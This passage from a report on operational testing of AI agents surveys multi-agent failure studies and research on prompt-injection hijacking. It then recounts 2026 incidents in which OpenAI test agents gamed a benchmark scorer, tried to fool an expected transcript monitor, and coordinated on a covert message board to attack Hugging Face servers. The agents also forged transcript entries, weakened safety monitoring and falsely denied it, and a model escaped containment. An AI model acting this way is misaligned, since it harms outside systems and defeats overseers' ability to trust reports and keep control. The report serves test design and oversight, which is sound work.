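If all three agents make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the two extra agents add cost without improving accuracy.

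Copies of one model are likely to be closer to the second case. They have the same training and therefore the same blind spots, and if they also receive the same document, they may misread the same sentence. Separate runs of a prompt are in effect separate copies answering it, so the table above shows how often copies fail together. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2% of single tries. If errors were independent, four copies would all be wrong about once in four million prompts. They were all wrong on 2.1% of prompts, so for this model on these tasks, asking four copies was almost no better than asking one.

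The weaker models gained more from repeated tries. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right on 69% of single tries, and it was right at least once in four tries on 84% of prompts, though someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

Using models from different companies reduces the problem but does not remove it. In one set of four versions of a spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version produced 78 wrong results in 108 runs, compared with 11 in 324 for the other three combined. Something about that prompt misled models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, even though reviewers had checked that it was unambiguous.

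This matters when one copy of a model writes a program and another reviews it. A benchmark that reports only an average gives each agent's error rate but not how often the agents fail on the same tasks. Evaluators who keep the results for each task can calculate this overlap without running the agents as a team.

### What goes wrong inside a team

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 logs from seven systems in which several agents divide up a job, such as programming, mathematics or general office-style tasks. Six experts read about 150 logs, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and listed 14 kinds of failure. A language model then used the list to label the full collection.

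In one log, a supervisor agent had to sign in to a phone service. The agent in charge of the phone did not tell the supervisor what format the username needed, and the supervisor did not ask, so the sign-ins kept failing until the task failed. The Navy found this kind of interface fault between its combat systems, but the two agents could have fixed theirs with one sentence.

Such cases were a small part of the total, however. These were the most common failures, as shares of all those labelled:

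| Kind of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| Acting differently from the agent's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Not recognising that the task is finished | 12.4% |
| Not following the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% |
| Checking it incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |

A single agent can do any of these things. The two kinds that most clearly need a second agent, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information from it, made up less than 3% of the total. So a single-agent benchmark could have revealed most of these kinds of failure, just as developmental testing could have revealed most of the faults that DOT&E counted in 2016. The comparison is inexact, because working in a team may make ordinary failures more common. For example, an agent may repeat a step because it was not told that another agent had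 done it, and the label would not record the reason.

The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, but these rates can't be used to rank them because they attempted different tasks. Most of the logs came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of that period or earlier, and current models would do much better on the same tasks. The labels are approximate because the labelling model found only 77% of the failures that the experts found in a sample.

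The most durable result is that a better design can raise an agent system's success rate even when the model stays the same. Cemri and colleagues tested this on ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. Clearer roles, with the "chief executive" agent having the final say, raised the success rate by 9.4 points. Checking the finished program against the purpose of the task raised it by 15.6 points. In the Defense Science Board's terms, the original reviewer agents had done some verification but no validation. They had approved a chess program because it compiled, without checking that it followed the rules of chess.

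All seven systems gave their agents a common workspace and a common owner. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the list of failures to agents that have separate owners and keep private records. This setting eliminates some of the earlier failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, and introduces new ones, including one the study calls "undiscovered capability". A team that works well inside one company therefore needs a new test before it deals with another company's agents.

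### When a team beats one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks, which Cemri and colleagues had not done. A single agent and four kinds of team received the same tools, prompts and computing budget. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the other three, the agents debated as equals, reported to an orchestrator (an agent that assigns the work and combines the results), or did both. The study covered 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. Its nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the newest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

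| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+81%) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9%) | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (+6%) | −11% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | 35.0% (+2%) | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2%) | −15% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39%) | −70% |

The percentages in brackets are relative changes, so the 81% gain on financial analysis is a rise of 28 points. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, but this figure obscures how much the results varied.

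Judging by the logs, the results seem to have differed so much because some tasks were easier to split among agents than others. To assess a company, one agent could read the news while another read the official filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. A single agent went through these sources in turn and ran out of budget before it had looked at enough of them. In the game, agents had to craft objects, which often took three moves: look up the recipe, place the materials, and craft. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it spent its budget on messages about a job that one agent could have finished.

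In the study, errors were "amplified" 17.2 times in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4 times in teams with an orchestrator. These numbers are estimates, from the text of the logs, of the extra work that errors caused, not of how much more often the teams failed. Over all the benchmarks, the separate agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and the single agent on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2.

Mixing models did not help much either. On the web research tasks, mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams whose members worked as equals scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. A mixed team may make fewer shared errors but still do worse if its weaker members make more errors of their own.

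Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to help when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of the tasks, and to hurt when it succeeds on more. The rule predicted the direction of the result in 15 of 16 further cases. But each case used only 20 tasks, so its result is uncertain by about 20 points either way, and the statistical term behind the threshold was no longer significant under a stricter analysis. A single-agent benchmark may therefore give a hint about whether to try a team, but it cannot show how well the team will work. The financial and game results show that a team can do much better or much worse than expected.

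### Adding a customer

None of those six benchmarks included a person who could change the request halfway through. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule in customer service. A language model played the customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The customer revealed information gradually and sometimes asked for things company policy did not allow. In the phone company tasks, the customer also had to change settings on a phone, so success depended on two parties acting on the same equipment.

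The study compared a single agent with a team of three copies of the same model. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and an adviser interpreted the company's policy. In about 7,950 conversations, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic validity checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, the team scored 28 points lower on average. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a limit on its budget, the team at best matched the single agent, while producing 5.5 times as much text.

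Yang and Shi found that using a team of agents did not measurably reduce wrong changes to the database, even though having one agent plan each change and another carry it out should have helped prevent them. The team more often ran out of budget or did nothing.

A design fault in the team of agents weakens this result. The orchestrator was not given the list of commands that the database agent could use, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi reported the fault and built a corrected version, but did not run the full experiment on it. The study is therefore good evidence against this team but only modest evidence against teams in general. The fault is also a small emergent failure, since both agents were competent copies of the same model and the problem came from one agent's lack of information about the other's tools.

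The models were newer than some in the earlier study but mostly small. They included GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and two small versions of Qwen 3.5. The experiment does not show how a team of late-2026 frontier models would perform.

Changing the language model that played the customer affected results as much as changing the agents. In the one case where the team and the single agent had tied, the team came out 10 points ahead when a different model played the customer. Yang and Shi also cite an experiment in which the same kind of swap raised a fixed agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. In another, GPT-4.1 did about 18 points worse when it had to work through a simulated customer than when it controlled all the tools itself. Simulated customers are often more cooperative than real ones, so the drop may be larger with real customers. Because the simulated customer affects the score,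 evaluators have to show that it behaves enough like a real one, as the Army has to do with its simulated radars.

### A market run by agents

A customer's agent may soon have to deal with many businesses' agents at once. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 agents bought for customers and 300 sold for restaurants or building contractors. A buying agent searched for businesses, asked about items and amenities, received offers and paid for one. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

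They scored a purchase by the customer's benefit:

value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the business met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. The value was twice the average price of what the customer wanted. If a meal normally costs $10, a suitable one bought for $9 gives a benefit of 20 − 9 = $11. The same meal from a restaurant without the parking the customer needs gives −$9.

When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible benefit. The agents did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but the leading models still beat a buyer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the amenities. So talking to the sellers' agents was useful, and the crowded market did not cause a general collapse.

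When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was using its lowest reasoning setting, which may explain part of that drop. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

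The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the type of business, they chose the first of three offers 60% to 100% of the time. This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but sellers in a real market would soon learn that a fast reply wins more business than a better price, and would spend money on replying faster rather than on lowering prices.

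A single-agent benchmark could have revealed the habit of taking the first offer by sending one agent three offers at intervals. It could also have revealed the trouble with long search results, which depends on how much one agent has to read, not on how many other agents are trading. Showing how much customers would lose overall required the simulated market. The simulation could not show sellers adapting to the buyers' habits, because no participant learned from one transaction to the next.

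Some sellers tried to cheat by using false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the cheating seller. If most buyers in a market used the same vulnerable model, a seller would need only one such trick to exploit most of them.

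All the businesses and customers were synthetic, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Several model generations have appeared since, so the size of these effects in current models is uncertain.

### Two weeks among people

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a trial much closer to real use. The agents ran in a live laboratory environment with their own email accounts, access to Discord (a chat service), files and a command line, and memory that persisted between conversations. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, both as ordinary users and as attackers.

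The resulting paper presents eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used up resources without limit. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the computer's state showed that it had not.

Many benchmarks could not have revealed the obedience to strangers, because the only person in them is the agent's owner. Unsafe practices can spread only in a test with at least two agents. An agent could falsely report success in any benchmark, and a hidden check would mark the task as failed. But the score would not distinguish an agent that admits failure from one that conceals it. That difference matters a lot to the owner, who can do the task another way if they know it failed.

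The study was exploratory and gives no failure rates. Its eleven selected cases cannot show how often such failures happen, although it also describes some attacks that did not work. The participants were twenty AI researchers looking for weaknesses. They will find more than twenty office workers would, but they may miss the mistakes that office workers make. An operational tester would want both groups, and would record the hours of ordinary use to calculate a failure rate.

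The trial was small and lasted only two weeks. Some evidence about larger groups of agents has come from accidents, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

### Instructions hidden in the data

An agent that reads email receives its owner's instructions and the contents of the messages as one stream of text. An attacker can exploit this by sending an email that contains instructions, for example to forward the owner's files to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the attacker has hijacked it without breaking into any computer.

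In early 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested how well an agent resisted such attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the experiment, which used the public benchmark AgentDojo. The benchmark gives an agent a legitimate task in a simulated office, travel service, chat system or bank, and hides an attack in the data. The agent used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models.

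The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they were not designed for.

Both tests used the same model, and only the attackers changed. A single-agent benchmark was enough to reveal the weakness once people had spent time looking for new attacks. When it used a fixed list of attacks, the benchmark measured resistance to attacks the developer could already have seen. DOT&E's repeat assessments of military commands have a similar weakness.

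CAISI also tested repeated attacks. It chose five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to running a harmful program, and made 25 attempts at each. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% for at least one success in 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, the second figure would have been close to 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder to trigger than others. An agent's owner would want to know which, because running a stranger's program is more dangerous than sending a stranger a harmless email.

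That model is now old, but newer ones have been tested on a larger scale. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. At least one attack succeeded against each model.

This result may be less serious than it sounds, because the contest averaged about 19,000 attempts per model and a single success counted as beating the model. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. Far more attacks succeeded against some models than others, and the more capable models were not always more resistant. Developers can evidently reduce the problem, but more capable models will not necessarily solve it.

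Some attacks worked across several models and many kinds of task. Attacks that had beaten a resistant model were particularly likely to work on a less resistant one, but the reverse was not true. Evaluators could save effort by developing attacks against their most resistant model and then trying them on the rest. Attackers can do the same, and their attacks are even more likely to carry over between copies of one model. Anyone can buy access to a popular model, practise on it in private until an attack works reliably, and then send the same message to every company that uses it.

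## OpenAI's agent incidents in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages on a board they had improvised.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 agent transcripts.

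### A benchmark with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. Each agent must use one specified weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from a practice target. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs, so it runs the benchmark with some of the usual safeguards off. In July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model trained for persistence and collaboration, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

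Many of the tasks have no solution of the specified kind. The benchmark's creators put the share at 30 to 40%. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. A never-solved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved.

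Agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. Within hours of setting up the board, they had a method for working out the flag for any task. But the benchmark's published paper led them to expect a second check, in which an AI model would read each transcript and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. The agents spent days trying to deceive this check, which, as METR understood it, OpenAI did not use.

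The evaluation was therefore already invalid as a measurement before it harmed anyone. An agent could have earned full marks without doing the task, and OpenAI might have mistaken the score for real ability.

### What the agents were looking for

The Decoder wrote soon after the incident that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, and OpenAI's technical report also describes a search for solutions. But METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

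A motive here means a purpose that appears in the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents from the hour when the most agents joined the attack, and one agent could have several.

| Purpose | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
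| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two rows are too close to settle the question. METR's conclusion relies more on a second round of labels, in which the model assigned each agent one main purpose. About 60 were labeled as the scorer and about 30 as solutions or records. If 15 of the 60 belonged in the other group, the two would tie at about 45.

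METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and thought the two purposes were often hard to tell apart. Its analysis relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

Other evidence supports METR more strongly. The agents could already work out the flags, and many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so an answer key would have been little use to them. METR is probably right about the main motive, but the 60% is a rough figure.

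In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. At least one agent called it malicious and did not take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

### Nobody made sure the agents were isolated

Isolation was supposed to protect outsiders, and it was also supposed to make the scores meaningful. By the earlier formula, a 60% score on 898 independent tasks has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If agents share discoveries in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of

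1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With invented values of 50 agents per group and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 10.8 and the standard error rises to 5.4 points. Shared answers also raise the score itself, and testers cannot correct for that unless they know which agents shared which answers.

The agents communicated through a store of software packages that OpenAI provided so that they could install programs without using the internet. As METR understood it, the store's makers had not designed it to keep users apart. An engineer could have tested whether it did, without any AI, by leaving a note in the store from one test environment and looking for it from another.

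By July OpenAI also had evidence that agents were communicating. Its technical report gives this sequence:

- On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in the store asking others for a missing file. More notes followed.
- On about 26 May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
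- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the store. Staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of it, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about.
- On 7 July the evaluations resumed. Agents had a new message board running the next day.
- On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, another alert started the investigation that uncovered it.

DOT&E would probably have classed this as a known problem that the program had underrated, like most of the problems it counted in fiscal 2016. OpenAI said that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response had not known that the board existed or understood its significance. These leaders could have kept the evaluations closed, and some of their colleagues had known about the board for weeks.

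The 6 July repair also needed a harder test than checking the old routes. Capable agents needed to search the rebuilt environment for new routes, with a second barrier around it in case they found one.

### What a smaller test could have shown

Even a single agent showed the tendency to leave the task's boundaries. On 8 May, an agent working alone on a task that needed files it could not reach tried to get internet access through the package store. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had increased during one of the research model's training runs, partly because training had sometimes rewarded it. It also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. An evaluator could have seen much of this by giving one agent an impossible task and plenty of time.

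Two agents and a shared store would have been enough to test for secret messages. A few dozen agents might have shown whether they would drop their own tasks to help one another.

Larger numbers made rare discoveries likely. Suppose that each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its environment. Among *n* independent agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^*n*,

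which is 1% for 10 agents and 70% for 1,200. With a message board, one success is enough for all of them. After one agent on the board confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files, the share taking part in the attack rose within hours from about 20% to over 90%.

Some of the behaviour depended on many agents working together. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents that had little budget left agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might help the others learn about the scorer. A lone agent could not have learned anything this way, because its run ended when it submitted its answer.

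This is close to an emergent failure, although the parts had not really passed their own tests. The controlled studies of agent teams would not have predicted its size, because they used at most a few hundred agents and deliberately gave them a communication channel.

### Damage outside the test

Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. They also used a customer's account on another, unnamed service and took over a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal. Modal told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that its own platform had not been compromised.

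Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion. Its staff then tried to study the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company had to run an open-weight Chinese model on its own hardware instead.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's own agents had probably been involved, and on 21 July OpenAI informed the public.

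OpenAI's test environment was supposed to work like a military cyber range, where an attack cannot harm anyone outside. The company had a good reason to turn off the model's safeguards, since they would have hidden its maximum ability, but turning them off left the environment as the main protection for people outside it.

In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also found that an automatic reviewer in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. These results suggest customers faced a much smaller risk than Hugging Face did. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself and already knew what kind of attack to look for.

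### The Medicare breach and other cases

In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

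By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later it described two more recent cases, reported in ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

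| Incident | Setting | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret message board | Training | From May | August |
| Medicare breach | A government portal | June | September |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Evaluation | 11–13 July | 16 July, from the victim |
| Weakened monitoring | Apparently routine work | Autumn | 20 October |

The best-documented failures occurred in training and evaluation, but developers keep detailed, searchable records of their own runs, so this does not mean that ordinary use is safer. The two monitoring cases seem to have come from everyday work and involved a different problem, in which agents read too much into an instruction. A benchmark that grades only the finished task could miss this even if the agent did it every time.

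The delays varied widely. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, so the public knew about it within days, but not who was responsible. The Australian government waited about three months. If a developer finds a breach before the victim does, the victim depends on the developer to report it and loses time it could have spent checking its systems.

The number of published cases does not show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI has not reported it as a share of all runs. The cluster in May and June could mean that agents were worse then, or that OpenAI searched those months' records more thoroughly after the July attack.

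### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its AI development for two weeks in August, the first time it had done so over safety concerns, according to Fortune (2026). The company said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though the incident had shown how urgent they were.

Despite the first repairs, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September, and the mechanism for shutting it down failed (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed*, 2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

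On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the new arrangements:

- Frontier training runs have no live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.
- OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of the test environments.
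- A central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Staff must review a model before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before release.

The company also monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

The containment tests address the July failure most directly. In October OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company's red-teaming agents had found ways to escape virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. The tests found real faults, which is encouraging. But they share a weakness with the military's red teams, whose skills fell behind those of the enemies they imitated, because today's strongest model may miss a route that next year's model will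 find.

The 35-second halt would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI took 11 days from the start of the message board to raise the alert that exposed the attack. At the board's average rate, agents would have posted about six more messages and files in 35 seconds. In June, staff had found the misuse but advised against stopping the run. A rule in OpenAI's technical report is more relevant to that mistake than a fast halt. Under the rule, staff are expected to pause the work if they receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. The failed shutdown in September suggests that OpenAI should practise halts regularly on real jobs.

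OpenAI said its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but a monitor tested on a famous past incident may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

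OpenAI's account, published before the suit, describes an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In October OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* stressed that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. The company has also acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond faster.

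OpenAI's own timeline weakens the claim that the combination was unexpected, because all three elements had appeared together by the end of June. Some kind of escape was foreseeable by then, but an attack by 700 agents on one particular company was much harder to foresee. The case may depend on which of these the law requires to have been foreseeable.

### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the July test with one condition changed, for example without the impossible tasks or without the message board. OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and closed it to researchers. METR never had the chance to query it.

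OpenAI also set the limits of METR's investigation. METR could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether agents had used the board to attack other targets, how well the safeguards worked, or the later breach of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from the redactions it marked. It acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

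Even the raw transcripts are imperfect, because agents had learned to make them show one command while running another. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations it noticed were small, obvious trials, but a successful forgery would be hard to notice. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credit, or roughly $300 a transcript, and AI still did most of the reading.

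OpenAI has publicly described its offline training, containment tests and 35-second halt, but there are no public independent measurements of how well these repairs work. Useful figures would include how often the red-teaming agents still escape, how many practice halts succeed, and how long OpenAI takes to notify the owners of systems its agents have entered. Outside evaluators who now work inside AI companies may be able to check some of these.

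## Designing an operational test for AI agents

OpenAI's July evaluation exposed a failure that nobody had designed it to find. The military failures also appeared under particular stresses, and a tester could deliberately apply similar stresses to AI agents.

| Case | Stress that exposed the failure | Could an earlier test have found it? | Matching condition for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Thousands of friendly flights and few enemy missiles | Partly; exercises had shown the identification fault | Mostly harmless messages, with a rare hostile one |
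| CEC, 1998 | Several combat systems sharing tracks | Yes, in linked laboratories | Agents and services with different owners and versions |
| WIN-T, 2012 | Distance, trees, movement and a full brigade's traffic | Partly; adding up the time slots would have predicted the radio's shortfall | Full load on shared tools |
| IBCS, 2016 | Soldiers running it for three days at a time | Mostly, by leaving the software running | Long runs without a reset |
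| Cyber assessments | Red teams attacking while people worked | Often; programs already knew of many flaws | Attackers who adapt during ordinary work |
| NGC2, 2025 | A security review of a new prototype | Yes, by checking who could open what | New versions every few weeks |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Impossible tasks, large budgets and a shared package store | Largely, with one or two agents | The same |

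In every row of the table, an earlier and cheaper check could have found at least part of the problem, but no single stress would have exposed all the problems. Running continuously for three days in a laboratory would probably have frozen the IBCS workstations, but a similar run would not have revealed that WIN-T's radio lost contact in the woods. A tester therefore has to choose several stresses that suit the agents' job.

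### What official guidance covers

The Pentagon has published a good deal of guidance on testing military AI, but little of it fits language models that use email and databases.

The operational testers' own rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature. AI agents run on generative AI, so the manual does not govern tests of them. Several of its requirements would still suit agents:

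- Testers keep a set of test cases that the developer never sees, including unfamiliar situations and faulty inputs.
- They test the model inside the complete system, with its users, and measure how often it performs unintended tasks.
- They check whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it.
- The program manager decides in advance what will trigger a new test after fielding.
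- Testers support monitoring in the field and ways to return to an earlier version if problems appear.

The manual has no procedure for testing agents that exchange messages, divide up a job or belong to different owners. Its closest guidance is for a single system that contains several models. Testers are told to consider each model and the models' combined results, and to record emergent behaviour, which the manual defines as unexpected patterns that arise when simple components interact. That definition would fit two agents that place the same order.

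The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers military systems that act physically in the world, including those that team up with other systems and with people, such as a group of drones. It leaves out business systems that do not physically act, which would exclude an agent that acts only through software, even if it can empty a bank account. The guidebook does note that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, subjective or untestable, a problem that anyone testing agents will meet. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also deals with developmental tests.

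The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has a more general framework with four steps. Testers try the model alone on data set aside for testing, connect it to the existing system, add the human operators, and finally run an operational test. Jane Pinelis, who worked at the office, described these steps at a 2022 workshop, which the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023) summarises. She favoured smaller, more frequent tests in many settings over one big test at the end.

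These steps would work for a single agent. For a group, testers would also need to run the agents together before adding human operators. At the same workshop, Thomas Longstaff of the Software Engineering Institute asked how anyone would test a very large military network once AI had spread through it and its behaviour changed as the adversary's did. The participants left that question open.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that requirements are hard to specify even for a single model, and expected testers to need entirely new approaches once AI is part of a larger system. It called for regression tests whenever somebody retrains a model, and for designers, testers and users to work together much more closely. This could make the testers less independent. The manual's withheld test cases partly address that risk,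 because testers can share an office with the designers as long as the designers never see the final cases.

DOT&E itself may struggle to apply this guidance. It wrote in *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of its fiscal 2025 report, that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analysis that the workforce still needs.

### Twenty purchasing agents

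Suppose a manufacturer wants 20 AI agents, all copies of one model, to do its routine purchasing. Each agent can send email, make payments and change the purchasing database. When an employee asks for an item, an agent requests quotes from suppliers, places the order, pays the invoice and updates the database. The figures for this company are invented.

Its test planners start with a mission profile:

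- On most days employees send 400 requests, or 20 per agent. On the last two working days of each month they send 1,000 a day.
- The average order costs $600. An agent may pay up to $5,000 without a human buyer's approval.
- About 150 suppliers reply by email, and a third of them use agents of their own.
- One request in 20 is impossible as written, because the item no longer exists or the department has spent its budget. The agent should explain this to the employee.
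- The database and the agents' notes carry over from one day to the next.
- About once a week somebody sends a false invoice, a false change of bank details or a message with hidden instructions.
- Two human buyers answer the agents' questions. No engineer from the vendor is present.

The planners should take these numbers from last year's purchasing records rather than from the vendor's expectations. The Army underestimated how much of each mission soldiers would spend running WIN-T's equipment in the commander's vehicle.

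It is easy to forget to include impossible requests in an operational test, because benchmark designers normally try to remove tasks that nobody can solve. In July, such tasks led OpenAI's agents to look for other ways to pass. A purchasing agent given an impossible request might buy the wrong part and record it as the right one.

### Measuring the purchasing

The obvious measure, the share of jobs the agents mark as complete, can include jobs that went wrong. Suppose the agents mark 392 of 400 requests, or 98%, as complete in one day. For 14 of those requests, the company bought the item twice because a slow database hid one agent's order from another. Another 6 orders used an expired price list. Only 372 requests, or 93%, went as the company wanted.

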